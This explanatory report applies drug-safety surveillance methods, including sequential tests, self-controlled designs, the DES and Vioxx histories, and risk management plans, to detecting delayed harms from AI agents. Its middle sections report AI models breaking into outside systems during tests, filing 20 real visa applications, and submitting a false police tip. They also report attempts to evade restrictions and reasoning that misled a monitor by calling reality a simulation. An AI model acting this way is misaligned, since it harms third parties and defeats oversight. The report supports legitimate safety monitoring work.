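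The analyst compares 4.6 with a critical value fixed before the first look, based on the false-alarm probability she will accept and how long she plans to continue. If she accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole period and plans to stop once the expected number reaches 20, the critical value is about 3.6. Since 4.6 is higher, she raises an alarm. None of the three insurers' figures would have reached the critical value alone, since even insurer A's give only 2.3.

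Testing more often raises the number of cases needed for an alarm. With 8 cases expected, an analyst who tests only once needs 14 cases, while one who tests continuously needs 17. But the analyst who tests continuously can stop early if the harm is large, since five cases are enough for an alarm at the point where only one was expected.

If all the extra RotaShield cases occurred in the week after the first dose, 40,000 vaccinated infants would be expected to have about four cases from the vaccine in that week and less than half a case by chance. A weekly test would have had a better than even chance of detecting the excess by the time that many infants had been vaccinated.

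The calculation depends on an accurate E. If the true expected number in the insurers' table were 12 instead of 8, the ratio would drop to 1.3 and there would be no alarm. Setting E too low creates false alarms, and many of the Datalink's early alarms were false, partly because background rates from earlier years did not fit the new data. One alarm that proved correct was for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which caused about one more fever seizure per 2,300 doses than giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

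For the bookkeeping agent, E would be the number of errors human bookkeepers would have made on the same jobs. Few companies have measured that. Weekly tests would also help little if most errors were found only at the January audit.

### Each person as their own comparison

People who take a medicine differ from people who don't, often in ways that no record shows. In a *self-controlled design*, researchers avoid this problem by comparing different periods in the same person's life. They need data only on people who experienced the harm.

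Suppose 60 infants had intussusception within six weeks of a vaccination. If the vaccine did not affect the risk, we would expect about 10 cases each week. Instead, 24 occurred in the first week and 36 in the other five, an average of 7.2 a week. The risk in the first week was about 3.3 times as high as in the later weeks. An infant's sex, inherited risks and family income cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both periods.

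Factors that change over time can still bias the comparison. Intussusception is most common from five to nine months of age, so researchers have to correct for age. They also have to be careful with the weeks before vaccination, which may contain too few cases because a doctor may cancel a vaccination after an infant falls ill.

The same comparison would suit companies that switch between an agent and human bookkeepers. Suppose 50 companies each used an agent for four months of a year and people for the other eight, and auditors later traced 30 serious errors to the agent's months and 30 to the human months. That is 7.5 errors a month with the agent and 3.75 without, a ratio of 2. Untidy suppliers or a complicated business can't explain the difference, since each company had the same suppliers and business all year. But a heavier workload might explain it if companies used the agent in their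 busiest months.

Self-controlled designs work best for harms that begin suddenly, soon after a short exposure. For a cancer that appears ten years after treatment, researchers don't know which years to count as the risk period. The designs are also harder to apply to the web shop, which has a period before exposure but none after it because the faulty code stays in use.

### What developers find in their own traces

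A developer that runs an agent on its own servers has an advantage over the FDA. Besides the exposure records, it holds traces of what the agent did in each job, and it can have an AI model read far more of them than any human staff could.

Anthropic's searches in 2026 are the best documented example. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and a day later it had identified the three break-ins at outside organisations, the earliest from April. According to The Decoder, two of the organisations had not noticed anything, so they could not have reported the break-ins.

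The search took a day, but nobody ran it for about three months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the review started two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes part of this. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, because a reviewer who reads 1% of transcripts has a 99% chance of missing a break-in that happened in a single run.

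The July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and was itself incomplete. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across another set of transcripts with internet access. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, about seven months earlier. In September Anthropic described a much wider search in two stages:

1. A scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%.
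2. A Claude model reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. When the target is that rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. If the model had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts in the second stage, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms.

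The wide search found the known incidents again, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that there were no others. The company knew about all four when it designed the search, and the first stage would have dropped any incident that left no web address in the transcript, as well as the bookkeeping error. METR will give outsiders a better idea of what the search missed. It has an agreement to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents.

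Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The safety filters for one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those for its autonomous coding mode would have blocked two. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the break-ins, so an unfamiliar kind of failure would be a harder test. Some models' reasoning text has become less reliable for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning described its situation as a simulation so often that a monitor reading it ruled out real harm.

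Monitoring can also show how often a problem occurs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one job. If a job takes 200 completions and the attempts are spread evenly, a rate just below 0.01% per completion would mean an attempt in almost 2% of jobs. The true rates could be higher, because the monitors may miss some cases.

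Usage studies measure exposure more than harm. Anthropic's tool Clio sorts batches of conversations into groups by similarity, and a Claude model then labels each group. This can reveal uses the company had not expected. But Dai and colleagues note that a collection of all chats provides different information from people's reports of problems. They also describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but without usage data nobody could say how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

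### The visa applications

AI developers have come closest to detecting problems late by searching old traces. Through such a search, Anthropic found the 20 incomplete visa applications that one of its models had sent to the US State Department. According to the company's account, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), staff extended the July review to tests in which the models were deliberately given internet access. They first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins and found none. Then they looked for milder cases, in which "a model interacted with real websites or systems in ways we didn’t intend".

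So searching the same transcripts with a different question can find different cases. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after searching for severe incidents, the milder cases would have remained unknown.

An unreleased research model switched to the real form because the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, which summarizes Anthropic's public report. The report does not name the agency. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* attributes the figure of 20 to a State Department spokesman.

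Reports disagree on how long the applications went unnoticed. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. Hoefer also gives May and then August, but no year. PJ Media puts the 19 in August 2025 and the single one in May 2026. Most of the applications therefore went unnoticed for one or two months by HuffPost Greece's dates, or about 13 months by PJ Media's.

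The 2026 dates have more support, but they would mean that the model filed 19 applications after Anthropic had begun its review and tightened its cybersecurity tests. That is possible, because the company did not cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until October.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a clearer case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page asked for information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and the police learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them. Probably nobody would have known without the search of old transcripts.

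In all these cases, the mistake was visible in the trace from the first day, but Anthropic detected it late. A model sent a form to a real address, and a monitor with the right instructions could have flagged it within seconds. Detecting a harm that only develops later is a different problem, because the trace may contain nothing that looks wrong.

### Linking traces to later outcomes

A trace ends when the agent finishes its job, so it doesn't record harm that appears later. Suppose an agent that schedules appointments for a clinic moves a patient's follow-up scan back by four months, and the patient's cancer is diagnosed late as a result. The late diagnosis appears in the hospital's records, but the trace shows only a confirmed appointment. If an agent leaves a clause out of a contract, the dispute may reach a court two years later. A bookkeeping agent's errors show up in the corrected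 accounts and in the loan based on the wrong ones.

Some hidden faults can be found from the trace alone. The web shop's faulty access check was in the coding agent's trace from 10 March. By September, the developer might have had a better model that could reread the code and spot the flaw, weeks before the attacker used it. Rereading stored code whenever a better model becomes available would be useful. It would help less with the clinic, where only the patient's outcome could show that the delay mattered.

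For everything else, someone has to link the trace to a record that another organisation holds. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Method | How it would work | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer feedback | The company sends each later correction to the developer with the job's number | The developer sees parts of the company's accounts |
| Identifier in the work | The agent marks each ledger entry or piece of code with the number of the job | Low at first; anyone who sees the file learns that an agent wrote it |
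| Distributed query | Record holders run the same program and return only totals | Moderate; small totals can reveal a company, and someone has to match customers |
| Pooled database | One organisation stores the traces and the outcomes together | Highest; one leak exposes everything |

Customer feedback is the simplest to start, but it ends when the customer changes to another agent, which may be before the harm appears. An identifier lasts as long as the ledger or code that contains it. An auditor who finds a wrong entry in January could send its identifier to the developer, who could look up the release and, if it still exists, the trace. Identifiers speed up the investigation but don't help detect errors, because the auditor has to find the error first.

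A distributed query could detect an excess that no single auditor would notice, but it is harder to set up for agents than for medicines. An insurer in Sentinel usually holds both the prescription and the diagnosis, whereas an agent's developer knows which companies used the agent and those companies' auditors know which accounts needed correcting. To compare the two lists without exchanging names, both sides could replace each company's tax number with a code computed from it with a shared secret key. A separate organisation would then count the matching codes. It wouldn't learn the companies' names unless it obtained the key, which would let it compute the code for every tax number in the country and identify all the companies.

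Some organisations already hold both kinds of record. An accounting-software provider can see which entries an agent made and which of them people later corrected. A code-hosting platform can see when a programmer fixes a line that an agent wrote. These companies could run the query on their own systems, as insurers do for Sentinel. Corrections would be an imperfect measure of harm, because people correct harmless slips and overlook serious errors. But they would provide evidence of how the work turned out, which the traces lack.

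Small counts create a conflict between privacy and early detection. Publishers of US Medicare data must hide any count from 1 to 10, because a patient in such a small group may be recognisable. If an agent made 18 serious errors over 12 monthly releases, an average of 1.5 per release, that rule would hide nearly all the useful counts. A regulator that received the exact counts in confidence could still run the sequential test.

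Outside evidence is easier to obtain when an agent breaks into another system. Network logs and the victim's server logs record what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic for such evidence because a model that wrongly concludes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation may also mislead whoever reads its transcript.

A pooled database would make long follow-up easiest, because one organisation could track a company through several changes of agent and software. But it would also hold invoices, patients' appointments and source code from thousands of customers who may never be harmed. A narrower version could keep only each job's number, date, release and type of task, and the organisation could request the rest when an outcome looks suspicious.

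## Phase IV studies and harms with long delays

A *Phase IV study* is a study of a medicine after its approval. Active surveillance searches records continuously, whereas a Phase IV study is usually designed to answer one question, such as whether a painkiller causes heart attacks. Researchers can choose the participants, the comparison and the length of follow-up to suit that question. With enough funding, they can follow participants for three years if a harm takes that long to appear.

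### Four designs

| Design | How it works | Question it answers | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the medicine, and researchers count harms in both groups | Does the medicine cause more harm than the alternative? | Finds only harms that appear before follow-up ends |
| Cohort study | Researchers follow users and non-users, often through old records | How often does the harm occur with and without the medicine? | Old records can supply years of follow-up at once |
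| Case-control study | Researchers find people with the harm and compare their past with that of similar people without it | Did the affected people use the medicine more often? | Works after any delay if records or memories of use survive |
| Registry | An organisation enrols everyone with a certain disease or treatment and keeps recording what happens to them | What happens to these people over the years? | Can stay open for decades, but people drop out and there may be no comparison group |

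Only randomisation protects against unmeasured differences between the groups. The other three designs are cheaper and can cover far more people or years.

Long follow-up doesn't help if the analysis ignores latency. Suppose a medicine doubles the cancer rate, but only from the sixth year of use. A cohort study that follows people for six years and counts every year equally will find an increase of 17%, because the rate doesn't change in the first five years. Researchers therefore often leave out the first years after exposure, which requires a rough idea of how long the harm takes to develop.

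### Diethylstilbestrol

Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen developed in 1938, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and other complications. Four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked (*Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol*, 2011). Its use declined but did not stop. The trials compared pregnancy outcomes, so they could not have revealed a cancer that appeared in the women's daughters 15 or 20 years later.

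Until 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Over the next three years, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues saw seven cases in young patients, nearly all of a rare type called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. The patients' mothers told Herbst that they had taken DES while pregnant.

*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a history of the resulting study, describes how he tested the idea with Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her. Then they interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about drugs taken during the pregnancy, and about bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, breastfeeding and X-rays.

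Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. So in seven of the groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, each of the five would be equally likely to be the one who took it, and the chance that it was the patient's mother all seven times would be (1/5)^7, or 1 in 78,125.

Case-control studies like this one are known to be vulnerable to biased recall. A mother whose daughter has cancer may search her memory harder than other mothers do. The interviewers also already suspected DES. But forgetting alone could explain the result only if about 28 of the 32 other mothers had taken DES and forgotten it. A more serious possibility was that problems in the pregnancies, rather than DES, had caused the cancer, since doctors prescribed DES to women who bled or had miscarried before. Bleeding and earlier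 miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, but the link between DES and the cancer was stronger. The three researchers asked for more data and advised against giving DES to pregnant women in the meantime.

They published in April 1971, and the FDA acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year, 33 years after the drug was developed. By then, five to ten million pregnant women and their unborn children had been exposed worldwide. Some countries kept using it into the 1980s, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a report on a later patient.

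According to the same report, the risk is about one cancer per 750 exposed daughters. At that rate, a cohort study would have had to follow about 6,000 exposed daughters into their twenties for an expected total of eight cases. Herbst and his colleagues also looked at another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 women with DES, and found one case. Those pregnancies would have produced some 330 daughters, among whom less than one cancer would be expected.

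Cancer registries later showed how long the danger lasts. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors commonly prescribed DES, with women born earlier. It used birth years because registries don't show what a patient's mother took. The women born in the DES years had higher rates of the cancer. This method works only when the harm is rare and the increase in risk is enormous. If 3% of a generation were exposed and their risk were 40 times normal, the rate for the whole generation would roughly double. If their risk were only 1.5 times normal, the rate would rise by 1.5%, too little to notice.

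### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, treated conditions such as arthritis and caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. More than 80 million people took it. Many were elderly, and a heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis is not surprising. According to *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital records, a doctor in the early 2000s was very unlikely to have connected a heart attack with rofecoxib and reported it.

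The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a randomised trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, mainly to see which was easier on the stomach. The 8,076 patients had rheumatoid arthritis and took their drug for a median of nine months. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) gives the full count as 20 heart attacks with rofecoxib and four with naproxen, over about 2,700 patient-years in each group. The relative risk was 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.

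They wrote as editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial in 2000 with three of the 20 heart attacks missing. At least two of the trial's authors had known about those three for more than four months before publication. Leaving them out lowered the relative risk only to 4.25, but it supported a misleading conclusion that the risk depended on whether a patient already needed aspirin for a heart condition.

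VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) reports that the published VIGOR article presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen, and that regulators were prepared to accept this. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. A warning about heart risks was added to rofecoxib's American label in April 2002, but sales continued.

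The APPROVe trial settled the matter, although it was designed to test whether three years of rofecoxib would stop growths in the bowel from coming back. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report the results for 2,586 patients, about half of whom took a placebo. A committee that did not know who had taken which pill reviewed each suspected heart attack, stroke or similar event.

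| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Confirmed events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The comparison did not involve naproxen, so the earlier explanation no longer applied. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, three weeks after writing to Australian doctors to reassure them about its safety.

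The table also shows why individual doctors noticed nothing. A doctor with 50 such patients would see an event about every 16 months if they took rofecoxib, compared with about every 30 months if they didn't. Heart disease alone could easily produce either pattern.

Much of the delay in the rofecoxib case may have been in detecting the harm rather than in its onset. Bresalier and colleagues found that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which suggested a delayed harm. That reading is doubtful because the entire placebo group had only 26 events, too few in each half of the trial to show when the risk began, and VIGOR had found a large difference after a median of nine months. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the data were compatible with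 an early increase that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

Studies of patient records added further evidence. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005), led by David Graham of the FDA, used Kaiser Permanente's records on people who had taken painkillers of this kind from 1999 to 2001. It was a *nested case-control study*, in which cases and controls come from the same cohort. The researchers matched each of 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death with four other people from the group. The odds of a heart attack were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with the similar drug celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high at rofecoxib doses above 25 mg a day. The study found no protective effect from naproxen. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports the study's estimate that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra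 cases of heart disease.

The Kaiser data ended in 2001, but the results came out after rofecoxib was withdrawn. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched old European health records covering 30 million people and found that they already showed a clear excess of heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. In VigiBase, the reports did not reach the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards.

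The comparison probably favors the health records. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and they acknowledge that getting access to the data might have added a delay of up to a year. The three search terms they list for VigiBase do not include the plain "Myocardial infarction", so they may have missed earlier reports there.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, did correct for such differences, though they already knew which harm to look for. They used British general practice records to study 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. A nested case-control analysis found an 18% higher risk in current users than in past users, and would have needed three years of data to detect the increase.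 A self-controlled analysis, with the three months before each event as the risk period, found an 83% increase and needed two years. But they note that rising use of a drug inflates this second estimate, and use of a new drug normally rises in its first two years.

MDedge describes another retrospective analysis, which pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials and concluded that the risk was visible well before the withdrawal. Merck said the analysis used flawed methods, and its authors had all consulted for people suing the company.

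### How many companies a study would need

Doctors noticed the harm from DES because they saw seven cases of a cancer that was very rare in young women. Heart attacks are common, so one in a patient taking rofecoxib didn't point to the drug. The excess could be found only by comparing patients with people who hadn't taken it. Accounting errors are also common, so detecting an excess caused by an AI agent requires a similar comparison with work done without the agent.

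Suppose auditors find a material error, one big enough to mislead a lender, at 2% of small companies that keep their books without an agent and at 3% of those that use one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's *power*) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. These choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

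*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800*

So the study needs about 7,600 companies, and its result depends on finding about 114 errors in one group and 76 in the other. If the agent raised the error rate only to 2.5%, the study would need about 27,600 companies, or 13,800 in each group.

A case-control study would be smaller. If half of all companies use the agent, about 60% of those with an error will be users, compared with about 50% of those without. Detecting that difference takes around 365 companies with an error and 365 without. That is still far more than the eight patients of 1971, and investigators would have to find 365 companies whose auditors caught a material error and whose records show whether an agent made the entries.

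Neither design can shorten the wait for errors to surface. If they surface only at the January audit, a study that runs from February to March will find none in either group, even with a million companies. A developer could then truthfully announce that a very large study had found no difference.

### A trial of a bookkeeping agent

Medical AI offers few models for such a trial. Balendran and colleagues point out that many FDA-authorised AI devices have not been validated at more than one site, and that prospective studies are even rarer. They do cite a study of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, which examined the system's effects on patients and nurses' decisions as well as its accuracy.

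An accounting-software company that plans to release an agent could run a randomised trial without permanently denying the agent to anyone. It would invite 8,000 customers, choose half of them by lottery to get the agent in February, and give it to the rest a year later, after the audit. Companies often release new features in stages anyway. The lottery prevents the early group from consisting of the keenest or most disorganised customers.

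The second group's wait has to match the latency. If that group received the agent after three months, only entries from those months could be compared fairly. The auditor could still sort the errors by date in January, but those three months would contain only about a quarter of the year's errors, so each group would need about 15,600 companies.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish the outcome they will count, for example "an error that changes the year's profit by more than 5%". Otherwise they could test 20 kinds of error and report whichever differed by chance. They should also fix the closing date in advance, to avoid a dispute like the one over which late events belonged in VIGOR's results.

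Auditors should not know which companies had the agent, just as the APPROVe committee did not know who took rofecoxib, so any job numbers the agent leaves in the ledger would have to be hidden. Every company also needs an equally thorough audit, but many small companies are not audited at all. At $5,000 each, 8,000 audits would cost $40 million. Checking a random sample of entries at each company would be cheaper, but it would miss errors that show up only in the accounts as a whole.

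Follow-up has to continue after the developer replaces the release or the customer cancels. The APPROVe researchers originally planned to record events during treatment and for 14 days afterwards. After stopping the treatment, they extended follow-up by at least a year and reached 84% of the participants. Without the extension, they would have had no data on whether the risk persisted. In a trial of coding agents, a 14-day limit would miss harms like the one in the web shop, where the faulty access check caused damage seven months after the agent had finished.

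### When nearly everyone uses an agent

The comparison companies may start using agents on their own, perhaps because their bank or email program includes one. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it makes the two groups more alike. The table assumes that these other agents also raise the error rate from 2% to 3%.

| Comparison companies that use an agent | Their error rate | Companies needed per group |
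|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3,800 |
| 40% | 2.4% | 11,500 |
| 90% | 2.9% | 450,000 |

By the last row, the study is no longer practical, although the agents do as much damage as before. Researchers who started a study late could easily conclude that a new agent is no worse than "ordinary bookkeeping", because ordinary bookkeeping would already include the same fault.

Researchers would then have to rely on weaker comparisons. They could use audits from earlier years, much as White and colleagues used women born before 1947, but tax rules and auditing methods also change over time. They could compare heavy users with light ones, since a risk that rises with use is some evidence that the agent causes the harm. They could also compare two agents, as the Kaiser study compared rofecoxib with celecoxib. That shows which agent is worse but cannot reveal a harm that both cause, and VIGOR showed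 how easily people can misread a comparison between two products.

The best remedy is to measure human error rates now, while many companies still work without agents, because that baseline can't be collected later. Paying a few thousand randomly chosen companies to stay without agents for several years would also help, though some would refuse and the rest might not be representative.

Results may also arrive after the developer has replaced the model. A trial that starts in February, waits for the January audit and takes three months to analyse will produce results after 14 months. If the developer releases a new model every month, the trial's model will be 14 releases old by then, and the developer can say that the findings no longer apply.

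One reply is that successors often share training data, methods and tools with the model tested in the trial, so they may share its faults. Medicine has a similar problem with drugs that work in the same way. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, Langton and colleagues wanted proof of heart safety for every drug in its class. A trial of celecoxib, another drug in the class, with 8,059 patients had found no excess of heart attacks, strokes and angina (0.9% against 1.0% with older painkillers), but Langton and colleagues did not consider this enough because nobody had studied the drug's long-term safety. Celecoxib's similarity to rofecoxib was a good reason to investigate it, but did not show whether it caused the same harm.

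Checking is much quicker with agents. If the trial shows that the old model misfiled equipment purchases, the developer can run the same stored jobs through the current model in a day. It took a year to learn which errors matter, but checking whether a successor still makes them doesn't require another year. The findings also remain useful to anyone who still relies on the old model's work, such as a shop running code the model wrote in March. If the new model makes different mistakes, however, the old jobs may not expose them.

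### Required studies that arrive late or never

Before 2007, the FDA could require a company to study a drug after approval only in special cases, such as when the agency had approved the drug early, based on provisional evidence. Congress gave it a general power to require such studies in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, passed three years after the rofecoxib withdrawal. The agency can now require a study or a trial, at approval or later, to assess a known serious risk, to investigate a signal of one, or to look for a serious risk that the available data suggest. It must first find that spontaneous reports and active surveillance would not be enough, and it can require a trial only if other studies would not be enough either.

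The Act separates these *postmarketing requirements* from *postmarketing commitments*, which companies agree to without a legal obligation. Commitments provide little information about harm to patients. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics approved by the US Food* reports that only 15% of commitments for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 were clinical studies, and most of the others dealt with manufacturing quality.

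Companies must report every year on the progress of each required study. If they miss a deadline without good reason, the FDA can fine them up to $250,000 per violation, rising to $10 million in a single proceeding if the violation continues. A drug with a billion dollars in yearly sales brings in $10 million in less than four days.

Many studies have still come late. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. MedShadow, a health website, reports that five to six years later, companies had completed 54%, were still working on or had delayed 25%, and had not started 20%. The FDA disputed the criticism. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, searched the agency's warning letters since 2012 and found one about a required study, sent to Merck over two diabetes drugs.

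The FDA's own reports are more favorable. According to RAPS, the agency found that most open studies were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year, and it had added an average of 299 requirements a year since 2018. But a study can be on schedule if its deadline is five years away and it has produced no results yet. The FDA can also release a company from a requirement if the study is no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful information, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*.

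Under the same rule, an AI developer could escape nearly every long study by waiting until it had retired the model or until no unexposed companies were left to compare. A law for agents could apply the requirement to the developer and its whole model family instead of to one release. It could also require enrolment of the comparison companies before general release and set the first deadline shortly after the first yearly audit.

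## Risk management plans and action on a signal

Before a long study begins, someone has to decide which harms to look for and how to act on the results. In the EU, a drug company sets this out in a *risk management plan*, which it submits with its application to sell a new medicine. The regulator can demand changes before approval, and the company has to keep the plan up to date afterwards.

### What a plan contains

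The plan sorts the important risks into three groups. *Identified risks* are harms that good evidence links causally to the medicine. *Potential risks* are harms that researchers suspect but have not confirmed. *Missing information* covers uses and patient groups that nobody has studied enough, such as pregnancy or treatment over many years. The plan for the diabetes medicine semaglutide, for example, has listed worsening diabetic eye disease as an identified risk, cancers of the pancreas and thyroid as potential risks, and use in pregnancy as missing information.

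For each risk listed in the plan, the company states how it will investigate the risk, reduce it, and check that the measures work. The thyroid cancer entry is based on tumours in rats and mice, and no ordinary trial could run long enough to settle whether people are at risk. Makers of this class of medicine have therefore had to support an American registry of new cases for at least 15 years. Keeping an unanswered question on the list helps with delayed harm because it reminds people that a lack of reports doesn't show the medicine is safe.

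The company also sends regulators *periodic safety reports*, in which it weighs new evidence of harm against the medicine's benefits and estimates how many people have used it. In the EU, these are normally due every six months for the first two years on the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years. A developer could report on an agent in the same way, but each report would have to update the figures in earlier ones, because some errors are discovered late. For example, a developer might know of three errors from a bookkeeping agent's first quarter in April, but 31 from that same quarter after audits the following January.

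Since 2013, medicines under additional monitoring in the EU have carried an upside-down *black triangle* in their leaflets, usually for five years, with a request to report any suspected reaction. There is little evidence that the symbol itself increases reporting. A similar mark for an AI agent would have to appear on the work it produces, because an auditor or a bank receiving that work never sees the agent's login page. If the five years restarted with every monthly release, the mark would never come off, and people would soon ignore it.

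For the most dangerous medicines, the FDA can require a restricted-use programme called a REMS (Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy). Only certified doctors or pharmacies may supply the medicine, and patients may have to enrol and take regular tests. The FDA first approved thalidomide in 1998, under an early programme of this kind. Where patients have to enrol, the programme also solves the denominator problem, because it lists everyone who took the medicine.

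### Do the measures change what people do?

Warnings alone can have almost no effect on prescribing. Cisapride, a heartburn medicine, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Researchers then checked records at three American sites and found that the share of users who should not have received the drug had fallen from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28%, and from 60% to 58%. The manufacturer stopped general sales in 2000.

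Stricter programmes do not always work much better. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so since 2006 American patients, doctors and pharmacies have had to register with iPLEDGE, which requires monthly pregnancy tests. At Kaiser Permanente, women became pregnant in 3.11 of every 1,000 courses of treatment under the previous, looser programme and in 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain.

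Some of the harm from the epilepsy drug valproate takes years to appear. About one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a malformation, which doctors can often see at birth. Up to 30% to 40% have developmental problems, which emerge only over the following years. Valproate had been on sale since the 1960s, but EU regulators did not tighten the restrictions substantially until 2014. They later checked the effect of those restrictions, concluded that many women still weren't getting information about the risks, and on that basis imposed a pregnancy prevention programme in 2018.

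Risk measures are easier to enforce on agents than on doctors. A doctor can ignore a safety letter, but an agent can't make a payment that the accounting program blocks. The weak point is then the people who approve the agent's work, such as an employee who approves 200 payments in one batch. Measures that work in one place may also fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. With improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

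### A plan for the bookkeeping agent

The table drafts a one-page plan for the invented bookkeeping agent, assuming general release on 1 February 2027.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and exposure | All releases since 1 February 2027; monthly totals of entries by release and permission |
| Identified risk | Books equipment as running costs when its memory holds a note about a similar purchase |
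| Potential risk | Pays a false supplier after a change of bank details; seen in tests, no confirmed loss |
| Missing information | Effects of use beyond six months; companies where several agents share the accounts |
| Planned study | Year-End Ledger Trial: 8,000 companies, half of which wait a year for the agent; audits in January 2028; results due 30 April 2028 |
| Measures to reduce risk | A person confirms purchases above $1,000 booked as running costs; someone phones the supplier before any payment to a changed account |
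| Checks on the measures | Each quarter, an accountant rereads 500 random confirmed entries and plants false invoices in test accounts |
| Rule for restricting permissions | Outside the trial, a person approves every entry above $1,000 from the seventh month of use. If the results are late, this extends to all entries |
| Records | Release, tools and a copy of the memory for six years; full traces for two |
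| Periodic report | Quarterly, with all earlier quarters restated |
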